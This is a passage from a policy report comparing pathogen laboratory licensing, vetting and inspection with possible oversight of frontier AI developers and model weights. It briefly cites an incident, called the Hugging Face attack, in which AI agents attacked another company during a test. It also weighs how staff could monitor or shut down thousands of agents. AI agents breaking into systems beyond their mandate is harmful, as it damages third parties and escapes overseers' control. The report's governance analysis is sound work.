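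These duties are limited by what a cloud provider can observe. It can see a customer's name, payments and electricity use, but it would need the customer's cooperation to learn whether a long job was training a language model or simulating the weather. FSAP's transfer rules don't have this limit, because a laboratory that ships anthrax knows what is in the parcel.

### Registers of models

Another approach is to register the model itself. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a confidential national database of frontier models, and cites FSAP among its precedents. A developer would report the model's size, training computation, data, test results and the security standards protecting it, and would check the entry twice a year. Only the most capable models in a family would need current entries.

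The register that McKernon and colleagues propose is deliberately much weaker than pathogen registration. It would not include licensing or mandatory standards, and a developer would register a model only before deploying it publicly. If a company trained a model and used it privately for a year, the model would be missing from the register for that year. The entry would include general information about the hardware, but not enough for an official to find every copy of the model.

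The enforcement idea is better. Organisations that use a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered, and developers that failed to register would face fines based on turnover. FSAP's transfer rule also places a duty on the other party, because a sender may supply only a registered laboratory. If cloud providers had to make the same check before hosting a model, an unregistered developer would have trouble finding customers or machines. A developer with its own data centres and no outside customers would escape the check.

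*Certified Safe* (2024), which is modelled on aircraft certification rather than pathogen law, would intervene earlier by requiring authorisation before a large training run. The regulator would verify agreed security measures at that point, so someone would have to inspect the systems to be used for training. The proposal calls for urgent research into tracking and detecting computing use, because certifying models helps little if the regulator can't find unauthorised runs.

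Neither design had become US law by December 2026. The existing legal registers, in New York and the EU, cover developers or models, not the places that hold the weights.

### Security levels for weights

Laboratory biosafety levels prescribe features of a room. The best-known levels for model weights describe the attacker instead. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five of them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

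| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This would partly restore the single location assumed in pathogen law, but it conflicts with serving customers from many regions. They thought that security level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

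RAND's levels are advice, and a regulator would need to turn them into requirements that an inspector can check. The EU has gone furthest in that direction. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they keep an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, as US laboratories can for some precautions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection.

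Some precautions work much like a wall. When Anthropic introduced its level 3 protections in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A thief could send that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second it would take about 44 hours, which gives security staff time to notice and cut the connection. Such a limit is practical because text answers are tiny compared with the weights, although a site that serves millions of customers needs a higher limit than one that only trains models.

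Anthropic also began requiring a second person to authorise access to weights. Laboratories have debated a similar two-person rule for years, and the National Research Council reported criticism that even a careful observer might miss the theft of a tiny amount of a pathogen. The rule should work better for weights, because a computer can block the release of a file until the second person approves.

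### What works without a single location

Access control is the part of laboratory licensing that adapts best to AI developers. A computer system can record every connection and every file an account reads, which is more than a laboratory's door log contains. But administrators may be able to alter the records, so a regulator would want copies stored where the developer's staff couldn't change them.

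An authority could still know who lawfully holds a model if it registered cloud providers as well as developers and required them to keep a current list of sites. The list would have to describe systems rather than individual copies, since a provider may load the weights onto new machines many times a day. Requiring approval would make sense when a new company received the weights or when the weights moved to a site with different security.

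Tracking transfers is harder, although the FSAP procedure would work better for authorised ones, because the recipient could compute a digital fingerprint of the file and confirm that it matched the sender's. A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 could have supported a tracking system. It required a licence for many exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because it covered only exports, a transfer between two American companies would have needed no approval. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

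Unauthorised transfers of model weights would be harder to detect than the loss of a pathogen shipment. If a parcel is late, the recipient notices within days, but nobody is expecting a stolen file. The authority would depend on the developer noticing unusual traffic as the weights were copied out. An inventory check afterwards would find nothing missing, because the developer would still have its own copy.

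## Named responsible officials and vetted staff

If a model's weights leak or its agents attack another company, the authority has to reach someone who can find out what happened and stop it. Pathogen laws make laboratories name such a person in advance. Several also require the government to vet anyone who could get hold of the most dangerous material.

Titles such as "responsible official" or "accountable executive" can cover four functions:

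- A contact answers the authority's questions and sends it reports.
- A manager with stop power can halt work, even if a senior colleague objects.
- A certifier signs a statement that certain facts are true, for example that the alarms work.
- A punishable person risks a fine, a ban or prison for neglecting their duties.

One person may perform all four, but some laws create only a contact, who may have no influence over the work.

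### Who answers for a laboratory

The responsible official in the US select agent programme (FSAP) has elements of every function. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the official must have the authority to act for the institution and must ensure that it follows the rules. The regulation doesn't mention a power to stop work, but an official could hardly ensure compliance without one. The official must also be physically present at the laboratory, not just reachable by telephone or video, to respond to incidents in time. The 2006 version of the regulation, archived as *Responsible Official*, didn't include this requirement.

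The official must ensure yearly inspections of each room where the laboratory stores or uses select agents, and must document any problems and how the laboratory fixed them. If a procedure for killing a pathogen fails, the official must investigate. They must tell the regulators immediately if they can't find the cause, or if the failure is discovered after the material has gone elsewhere. A rule like that might have exposed the Dugway laboratory's live anthrax shipments much sooner. An alternate with the same authority can stand in for the official.

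The responsible official also certifies the application for registration by signing it. Officials who break the rules can be fined, and the 2002 Act set the maximum civil penalty for an individual at $250,000. Lying to the federal government is a crime. But the official isn't automatically guilty of a colleague's offence.

Canada divides the functions among several people. The licence holder, usually an organisation, is legally responsible. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Roles and responsibilities of individuals associated with a Pathogen and Toxin Licence* (2026), an organisation that holds a licence must now name a representative as its contact for administrative matters. The biological safety officer is the contact for safety and security. Both must normally live in Canada so that the authorities can reach them.

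The safety officer must know enough microbiology for the risks involved. Canada's regulations require the officer to check that licence applications are accurate, arrange training and inspect the laboratory. Anyone working under the licence must give the officer the records they need. If a scientist ignores a warning, the officer must tell the licence holder in writing, but the officer's listed powers do not include ordering the scientist to stop.

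Under Justice Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), directors and officers who authorise an organisation's offence, or merely acquiesce in it, are also guilty of it, even if nobody prosecutes the organisation. Someone who recklessly disregards other people's safety and puts the public at risk can go to prison for up to ten years. For many lesser offences, proving that one took all due care is a defence. Naming a safety officer or representative doesn't reduce anyone else's obligations under the Act, so a chief executive can't escape responsibility by appointing one.

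Australia's responsible officer resembles the American official and deals with the regulator on the laboratory's behalf. In Singapore, a laboratory's operator appoints a biosafety coordinator and a committee but keeps the main legal duties.

### Officials without authority

Some laboratories appoint a responsible official who can't do the job. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Guidance for New Responsible Officials (RO)* (2021) gives examples from inspections. One institution's leaders had not given their official the authority to act for it. At another, the official and the alternate were sometimes out of town at the same time. One alternate couldn't open the current safety and security plans while the official was away.

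Between July 2019 and May 2020, inspectors recorded 39 departures from the rules on responsible officials. Twenty concerned the yearly internal inspections, which officials had skipped for some rooms or failed to document. None concerned a lack of authority, but this is only weak evidence that officials had enough, because a missing inspection record is easy to spot, while an official's lack of authority may not show until they have to overrule a famous scientist. The checklist in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official* covers the official's authority with a single yes-or-no item.

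A named official also doesn't guarantee honesty. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent. The rules already required the university to have a responsible official, but it did not report the infection to the CDC until the following year, after a campaign group had asked for its records.

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) requires the responsible official to give staff the contact details of two government hotlines, where they can report concerns anonymously and without going through the official. People rarely use them; FSAP mentions only one such report for 2024. Staff may have had little to report, or they may have doubted that they would stay anonymous in a small laboratory.

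### Named people in AI rules and proposals

The closest AI equivalent of FSAP's responsible official is the "responsible scaling officer" in the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer's job included approving certain decisions to train or release models, which gave the officer some power to stop them. The officer also received reports of non-compliance and had to inform the board about them. But Anthropic chose the officer and could change the job whenever it revised the policy.

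ARI would make something similar compulsory, requiring every covered developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining its safety framework and putting it into practice. The framework would have to include the conditions for stopping development or deployment, so the officer would presumably need the power to stop work when those conditions arose.

US legislation has mostly been weaker. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement lists contact people. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance but doesn't make them name an officer. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and send the state attorney general a yearly statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An early draft made false statements perjury, but legislators removed the criminal penalty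 before passing the bill. Representative Khanna's planned bill would instead apply criminal penalties to employees whatever their title.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for risk within the company. Executives who run research or products manage the risks of their own work. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and can't also run the activities that create the risk. A board committee oversees the process, and internal or external auditors check it. This separation is sensible because an executive whose bonus depends on a launch is a poor judge of whether to delay it. But the AI Act's fines fall on the developer, not on these individuals. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps its technical documents and answers the Commission's questions.

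China requires companies to file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion, and has extended the requirement to many generative AI services. The filing names a person responsible for algorithm security and gives their contact details. This mainly gives officials someone to call, although China's cybersecurity law separately lets them fine managers directly responsible for some violations.

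The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on the board. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A committee can have real power, as OpenAI's safety committee does, which has had the authority since 2024 to delay a release. But the accord is voluntary, and a committee's members may each assume that someone else is checking the details.

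None of these arrangements is as strict as the UK's regime for senior managers in finance, which began with banks in 2016. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, and a written statement sets out their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

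The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked in 2022 whether financial firms should have a senior manager with specific responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought the existing duties were enough. The question was about firms that use AI, but the senior manager regime could be adapted to companies that build it. An authority could approve one executive to be responsible for securing model weights and another for isolating AI agents, and then investigate the responsible executive after a failure.

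| Rule or proposal | Who is named | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| UK finance rules | Senior managers | Manager, punishable person |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Responsible scaling officer | Manager with some stop power |
| ARI's blueprint | Officer for the safety framework | Manager, probably with stop power |
| FRONTIER Act | Contact people | Contact |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Senior staff, chief technology officer or above | Manager, certifier |
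| EU AI Act and code | Executives, board committee, EU representative | Manager, contact |
| China's algorithm filings | Person responsible for algorithm security | Contact, sometimes punishable under other laws |
| White House accord | Board committee | Oversight, but no named individual |

### Does a named person change conduct?

The best causal evidence that personal liability matters comes from nineteenth-century banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England bankers in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors only if the couple married after the change, so bankers who married later had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more heavily, were more likely to break lending rules and lost more money in the depression of the 1870s.

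This supports the idea that people take fewer risks when their own wealth is at stake, but it doesn't show that a title has the same effect. Those bankers stood to lose money directly from failure, whereas a modern executive loses money only if a regulator investigates and wins the case.

Evidence from the UK regime is more relevant but weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group.

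The regulators have also fined very few senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job for three more years. A fine of that size would probably not worry an AI executive with shares worth tens of millions, but a ban from the industry might.

Certification alone has a mixed record. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its accounts, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. Congress wanted to make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about fraud. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged under this law. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates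 had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Naming a responsible person probably changes conduct if that person can stop the work and has something to lose. Without power over the work, they may only be someone to blame. This is a real danger in AI companies, where a safety officer could be punished for a launch that the chief executive insisted on. Canada's rules address this well because appointing an official leaves everyone else's duties intact, and executives who acquiesce in an offence share the guilt.

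### One official and thousands of agents

At the end of 2024, institutions registered with FSAP had an average of about 39 approved people each. A responsible official could know most of them by name. A large AI developer has thousands of employees and may run thousands of agents at once.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difference. If an official had spent 30 seconds on each of the agents' 70,000 or so messages and files, reading them would have taken:

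70,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 583 hours

That is nearly 15 working weeks, for an attack that lasted three days and began on a Saturday. No official could have followed the attack by reading the messages. The company would have needed software to pick out the alarming ones, and the official would have needed to know how often that software missed one.

Officials can be held liable without personally knowing about every event. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the new system was ready. The regulator expected him to get good evidence from the people who had inspected the system's components, not to inspect every component himself.

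An AI executive could similarly be held responsible for knowing which agents have internet access, who tested their isolation, how quickly staff can shut them down and who is on call at weekends. If the agents still did something unexpected, the executive would have a reasonable defence only if they had checked all this. Physical presence would matter less than in a laboratory, because staff can usually cut off an agent remotely.

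Under Canadian law, prosecutors can convict an employer of an offence by proving that an employee committed it in the course of the job, even if they can't identify the employee. The employer has a defence only if it proves that it neither knew nor consented, and that it took all due care. The rule, as published by Justice Canada, applies to human employees and representatives, not software, but a new law could extend it to AI agents. Prosecutors would then not have to identify which of 700 agents broke into a server, and the company would have to show that its precautions had been adequate.

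The authority would also need to know how much oversight had passed from people to machines. ARI proposes that developers report confidentially every quarter on the automation of AI research, including the state of human oversight, and disclose material changes within four business days. From these reports, the authority might learn before an accident that an executive could no longer explain what the AI agents were doing.

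### Checking everyone with access

A responsible official may not be able to stop a colleague with access from stealing a pathogen, so pathogen laws also require vetting of other staff. In the United States, a laboratory must first decide that a person has a legitimate need for the agent, according to the statute in OpenJurist's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. The person then needs federal approval, which comes after the FBI searches electronic records. Approval lasts at most three years.

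The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* defines access to include the ability to gain possession of an agent, even if the person never touches it. A technician who knows the code to a locked room of cultures therefore needs approval, whatever their job. A visitor who can't reach the agents can enter with an approved escort instead.

The government must deny access to restricted persons, who include people with serious criminal convictions, people in the country unlawfully, and, unless they are permanent residents, citizens of states that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. It may also deny access to someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Applicants can appeal.

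Few applicants fail the background checks. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people whom the FBI had identified as restricted, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully. There was about one refusal for every 234 approvals, although the approvals include renewals and people who work at several institutions. The checks may also deter people who expect to fail.

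A records check can't detect a determined insider with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him access to anthrax. Since 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable, both before giving them access and while they have it.

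Canada's check is more intrusive but covers fewer laboratories, because it applies only to security sensitive biological agents. Applicants provide fingerprints, five years of addresses and employers, details of long trips abroad and information about their spouse. The government checks criminal records, police intelligence and credit history, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service does its own assessment. Officials then judge whether the person poses an undue risk. The American system mostly checks whether someone belongs to a forbidden category, which is faster and more predictable but misses risks outside those categories.

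Canada is also adapting its rules to remote work. Laboratories must already keep a list of everyone with access, including people who connect remotely. In its March 2026 guidance, the Public Health Agency of Canada describes a clearance as mandatory for remote entry to the most sensitive areas, but the section of the Act that would require this was still not in force in May 2026.

### Vetting AI staff

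An AI authority could borrow the American definition of access almost word for word. It would cover engineers who can copy the weights, administrators who can give themselves permission to do so, and perhaps some staff at cloud providers. It would not cover ordinary customers, who can send requests to a model but can't download it. A developer could reduce the number of people who need vetting by giving fewer employees access to the weights, which would also improve security.

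AI agents would need a different kind of check, because an FBI criminal record search can't vet them. An agent with the right password can reach the model weights as easily as an engineer can. The obvious substitute is to test the agent before giving it the password, but testing can be risky too, since the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

The EU's code already includes background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, but it leaves those checks to the developer. A company can look up a criminal record, but it can't search police intelligence or find out whether a spy agency suspects an applicant. Government vetting would add the most protection against foreign states, which are also the attackers that companies are least able to stop on their own.

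Staff vetting would probably burden foreign researchers most. For its *Global AI Talent Tracker*, the research group MacroPolo studied researchers who wrote leading AI papers in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, but a rule that excluded Chinese citizens would clearly remove many of the field's best people.

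The number of foreign researchers excluded would depend on which check the licensing authority copies. The fixed categories in the US Federal Select Agent Program would bar Iranian researchers without permanent residence but few other foreign researchers, since China isn't on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. A clearance like the one for US defence secrets, which is normally open only to citizens, would exclude far more people, including many who have worked at AI companies for years. Canada's system falls in between. Foreigners can apply, but they must supply a CV, any visa they need and police records from places they have recently lived.

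Vetting can drive some people away even when most would pass. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after federal prosecutors had spent several years investigating academics' links with China. Many were afraid and had considered leaving the country or giving up federal grants. Those investigations were much more threatening than a routine records check, so the survey is better evidence of the harm badly run vetting can do than of the effects of vetting in general.

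Clear grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would help, and the American and Canadian systems both have some version of each. Developers could also let researchers without clearance work on unreleased models through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, as laboratories let in escorted visitors. This would suit many experiments on a model's behaviour, but researchers who study a model's internals usually need the weights, so they would still need clearance.

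## How pathogen laboratories are inspected

The US select agent programme (FSAP) gets much of its information about a laboratory from the laboratory itself, through application forms, inventories and signed statements. Inspectors visit to check whether this information is true. They can see that a freezer is locked, but they usually can't tell by looking whether the spores in a vial marked "killed" are dead, so they have to rely on the laboratory's own tests.

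### Powers of entry

American inspectors can enter a registered laboratory at any time without preconditions, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections* (2019). The regulation, as quoted in the program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*, also lets them copy any records of regulated work. They won't sign a confidentiality agreement or release the laboratory from liability, and the laboratory can't require them to take a health screening. A laboratory that turns them away breaks the rules and can lose its registration, after which keeping its select agents would be a crime.

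Inspectors' right to see records covers only select agent work. If a laboratory notebook or staff health file also contains other information, the Federal Select Agent Program reviews only the relevant parts. Inspectors routinely interview staff, but the clause on inspections covers sites and records without mentioning interviews, so it gives them no express power to make anyone answer.

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) may enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think a situation is dangerous. They may take samples and photographs, copy documents, and require people to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prosecutors can't use those answers against the person who gave them, which should make it easier for a technician to admit a mistake.

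Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (HPTA) also allows inspectors to enter at any reasonable time, examine material and copy records. They need a warrant or the occupant's consent to enter a home. Neither the British nor the Canadian Act requires inspectors to give notice.

### Types of inspection

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections, which its annual report sorts by main purpose:

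| Type | Purpose | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New registration | Check a laboratory before it may hold any agents | 5 |
| Renewal | Review all rooms and documents before a certificate expires | 24 |
| Verification | Check the riskiest parts of a registration, often including past corrections | 141 |
| Amendment | Check new rooms or other changes before approval | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Review laboratories at the highest biosafety level | 9 |
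| Compliance | Examine known or suspected breaches | 2 |

In 2023, by contrast, the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 83 renewal inspections.

There were about 0.85 inspections per registered entity in 2024, but some laboratories are inspected far more often than others. In 2017 GAO warned that inspections might miss the highest-risk activities, partly because the programme had never formally identified them. The programme has since scored each laboratory on factors such as its size, agents and past compliance, and whether it works with animals or kills pathogens for later use. Laboratories supervised by the CDC can expect an inspection every year if they score 100 or more, and otherwise one between renewals. APHIS, an agency of the agriculture department, inspects all the laboratories it supervises every year.

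A laboratory that only stores agents, or is registered for agents it doesn't currently have, may get a remote inspection between renewals. Remote inspections became normal during the pandemic. Of 206 inspections in 2021, 106 were remote, 81 combined remote and on-site work, and only 19 took place entirely on site, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Future of FSAP Inspections* (2022). Inspectors can read a training record just as well from their own office, but they always announce remote inspections, so they can't catch a laboratory unprepared. In February 2017 the programme decided to make every verification inspection unannounced, but under its 2024 guidance, on-site verification inspections may be unannounced but don't have to be.

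The number of inspections seems to have fallen in 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports that year, including seven on inspections from 2024, and 12 inspections from December 2025 were still awaiting reports. That suggests about:

164 − 7 + 12 = 169 inspections

This is 14% fewer than in 2024. A lapse in government funding limited the programme's work from 1 October to 12 November, which probably explains much of the fall.

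### One visit from start to finish

Renewal inspections are always announced. At a university that works with the tularaemia bacterium, for example, the responsible official receives a choice of dates three to six months ahead, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for a Successful Inspection Experience* (2022). The lead inspector contacts the university four to six weeks before the visit, and the official uploads its plans and records about three weeks before the visit.

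The inspectors read these along with the registration, earlier findings, and the university's reports of transfers and incidents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), they may also look up the scientists' federal grants and published papers. This check is useful because a paper might describe an experiment that the registration doesn't mention.

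The lead inspector arranges interviews in advance, and the official confirms that the people are available and relevant, since inspectors would learn little from someone who has never had access to an agent. The university also has to provide escorts and suitable protective clothing. One of the programme's training examples is a laboratory that stocks protective clothing only in sizes too small for a tall inspector, because its own staff are small.

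One or two inspectors can finish a simple laboratory in a day, while a large site may need up to ten people for a couple of weeks. At the university, inspectors begin by checking that the rooms' layout, locks and barriers match the registration and comparing the vials in the freezers with the inventory.

Next, the inspectors look at the ventilation. A laboratory for dangerous airborne bacteria needs air to flow inwards from the corridor, with filters to clean the exhaust. The inspectors tour the machinery and read the certificates for filters and safety cabinets, along with the results of tests such as a simulated power failure. They also review the alarms and other security features.

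Inspectors then review documents, including training records, entry logs and, because tularaemia bacteria are a Tier 1 agent, records from the occupational health programme. They don't have time to read everything, so if a file is huge they may ask for entry records from certain months, or records of the last completed experiment or the last two times someone opened the inventory. They can then check whether the person who removed a vial also appears in that day's entry log.

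Inspectors interview staff to learn some of what the records don't show. A signed form shows that a technician attended a course on spills, but the inspector has to ask to find out whether the technician remembers what to do. Inspectors try to talk to staff during the tour, which saves time and lets them point to the equipment they are describing.

After the visit, the inspectors decide which observations are departures from the rules and how serious each departure is. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* groups departures as low, moderate or serious. The university should receive its report within 30 business days. If the inspectors find an urgent danger, they tell the university at once and issue a formal notice within 10 business days. The programme issued only two such notices in 2025.

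Under the 2018 guidance, the university then has 30 business days to respond, and 14 to dispute a finding with the programme's leaders. It uploads proof of each correction, such as a repair certificate or a rewritten procedure. A laboratory with more serious problems can agree to a corrective action plan with its own target dates. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix everything or risk suspension.

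The programme issued every inspection report on time from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 it issued 88% on time, and the funding lapse delayed 19 of the 20 late reports.

### Checklists

The inspectors work from checklists, 37 of which appear in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection*. Some cover general subjects such as training and security, while others cover one type of laboratory or one virus. Each item quotes the regulation or standard and gives the options "yes", "no" and "not applicable", with room for comments.

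A checklist stops a tired or distracted expert from forgetting a step. It also helps two inspectors reach the same result, and the laboratory can read it in advance to learn what the rules require. Checklists work best for dangers that people already understand and know how to control.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya find the evidence ambiguous on how checklists affect cheating. Clear standards leave less room for argument about what a rule means, but a laboratory that knows the checklist in advance can fix the listed items and neglect other faults. They suggest keeping the checklist secret, changing it often or inspecting without notice. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) publishes its checklists, so it relies on unannounced inspections to limit this problem.

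Inspectors who use a checklist can also end up focusing on whatever is easiest to record. Laboratory staff complained to GAO about inspectors who spent time matching nicknames in the records with registered names, such as "Rob" with "Robert". APHIS officials acknowledged that checking a lock is much easier than telling whether staff carry out a procedure safely.

British inspection relies more on judgement than American inspection does. HSE employs specialist inspectors with a background in microbiology, who examine the laboratory's own risk assessment. Where an American inspector might record that a laboratory has a written procedure for disinfecting spills, a British inspector might ask why the laboratory thinks the disinfectant kills the organism it works with, and how long that takes. The British approach can uncover a danger that nobody thought to put on a list, but it needs inspectors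 who know the science well, and two of them may reach different conclusions about the same laboratory.

### GAO's comparison with Britain and Canada

The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) 2017 review drew on a meeting of 18 experts, interviews at 18 American laboratories, and visits to the UK and Canada. GAO found that the UK and Canada focused on safety because their rules arose from laboratory accidents, and that both countries regulated all potentially hazardous pathogens. The US Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) grew out of terrorist incidents, and its inspections had historically put security first.

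Many of the experts doubted that this was still the right priority. Laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003, while the recent high-profile failures had all concerned safety. In 2024 there were again no reported thefts, but registered laboratories reported 83 releases, which include spills, needle injuries and animal bites. None caused illness. Nine laboratories or other holders reported losing an agent. One later found the material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after destroying a sample.

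APHIS officials replied that the programme had a mandate to focus on security and shouldn't dictate safety methods to laboratories. The first point fairly describes the programme's origins. The security work may have prevented thefts, so their absence doesn't prove it was unnecessary.

The British inspectors also had the advantage of working for HSE, an independent agency that specialises in health and safety. FSAP's two agencies had agreed not to lead inspections of their own laboratories, and in March 2015 they extended the agreement to all laboratories owned by the agriculture department. APHIS still led at least three inspections of such laboratories after the change, which its officials told GAO they had overlooked.

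The programme has carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. It now checks before each inspection that the right agency is in charge, and it has created 12 training courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. The courses address some of the complaints about training heard by GAO and by Anderson-Samways and Acharya. GAO's comparison of countries was qualitative and didn't establish which has the safest laboratories.

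### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories for work such as testing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that spores in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway could still grow. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had been shipping live spores for 12 years. About half of the batches still stored at Dugway contained live spores.

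Dugway was a registered laboratory, with the usual inspections of its rooms, staff and records. The shipments escaped FSAP's controls because dead anthrax isn't a select agent, so Dugway didn't need approval to send it and the recipients didn't need to be registered. An inspector could have examined every authorised transfer without finding these parcels.

The method of killing the spores was faulty. FSAP told GAO that it doesn't validate or verify laboratory procedures, because this is the laboratories' responsibility. Some of GAO's experts thought this gap might have contributed to the 2014 and 2015 accidents. An inspector who compared a laboratory's test results with its shipping records might notice that live material had been shipped, but only if the tests had detected it.

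Even a careful inspector could be misled if the laboratory tests only a small part of each batch. Suppose a batch contains 10 live spores, spread at random, and the laboratory tests 5% of it. The chance that the test finds none of them is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The laboratory would therefore have a 60% chance of having a genuine record showing the batch as dead. It would have to test about 26% of the batch to have a 95% chance of finding a live spore.

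New rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens. Inspectors can now ask for the evidence, but they still rely on the laboratory to do the experiments properly.

### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright

In August 2007 cattle in Surrey caught foot-and-mouth disease from a virus strain that laboratories had kept since the 1960s. Both main occupants of the nearby Pirbright site used the strain. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health used small amounts for research, while the company Merial grew very large quantities to make vaccine.

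HSE led the investigation and concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the drains. Merial treated its waste water with chemicals before sending it through underground pipes to a plant for final treatment. The water could contain live virus until it reached the plant, so the pipes were in effect part of the laboratory. They were old and damaged, and tree roots had grown into some. After heavy rain, contaminated water probably leaked into the soil, and lorries from building work on the site carried the mud past the first infected farm.

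Pirbright had licences to work with the virus, and inspectors from the agriculture ministry, Defra, were responsible for checking its containment. An inspector could see the treatment plant working correctly and not know that some of the water was leaking from the pipes before it got there. Finding the leak would have required a camera survey or a pressure test of the pipes.

People at the site had known for several years that the drains were in poor condition, but the institute and Merial disagreed about who should maintain them. Inspectors could therefore have discovered the danger by asking about maintenance requests and unresolved disputes. Defra was also poorly placed to be strict, because it was a major customer of the institute it regulated. The government moved inspection of animal pathogen laboratories to HSE in 2008, so the independence that GAO noted in Britain was partly a result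 of this accident.

### What inspectors can verify

At both Dugway and Pirbright, dangerous material escaped by a route that the safety system treated as harmless or contained. Inspectors who start with the freezers and locked rooms can miss such a route, and they can confirm only part of what they do examine:

| Subject | What an inspector can check | What an inspector takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
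| Security | Locks, barriers and alarms work during the visit | Staff use them properly the rest of the year |
| Inventory | Labels and locations match the records | The contents match the labels, and nobody has taken a tiny sample |
| Ventilation | Air flows the right way, and certificates are current | The contractor tested the filters correctly |
| Training | Staff have attended courses and can answer questions | They follow the procedures when nobody is watching |
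| Killed material | The laboratory has a validated method and test results | Every batch it ships is dead |
| Waste | The treatment equipment is running | All the waste reaches it |

More visits would help with some of these problems. A laboratory inspected for one week a year operates unobserved for the other 51, and unannounced visits give a better idea of how its staff work during that time. But unannounced visits wouldn't have helped at Dugway, where live and dead anthrax spores looked the same.

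According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the US health department recommended in 2015 that officials consider having third parties test select agent material. An inspector could pick a few vials of supposedly dead spores at random and send them to a laboratory with no stake in the result. Regular tests like this might have exposed Dugway's faulty method years before a customer did.

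## What inspectors of an AI developer would examine

If an inspector doubts that the spores in a vial are dead, another laboratory can try to grow them. With an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to pick some of the developer's safety tests at random and run them again on the same version of the model. A right to enter the building wouldn't be enough for that, because most of the evidence is in computer systems that the developer controls. Five kinds of access matter:

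- Documents, such as safety plans, test reports and minutes of decisions.
- Interviews with staff.
- Queries, meaning requests that the inspector sends to the model, with or without the safeguards customers face.
- Logs, which software writes automatically. They include records of who read a file and transcripts of what AI agents did.
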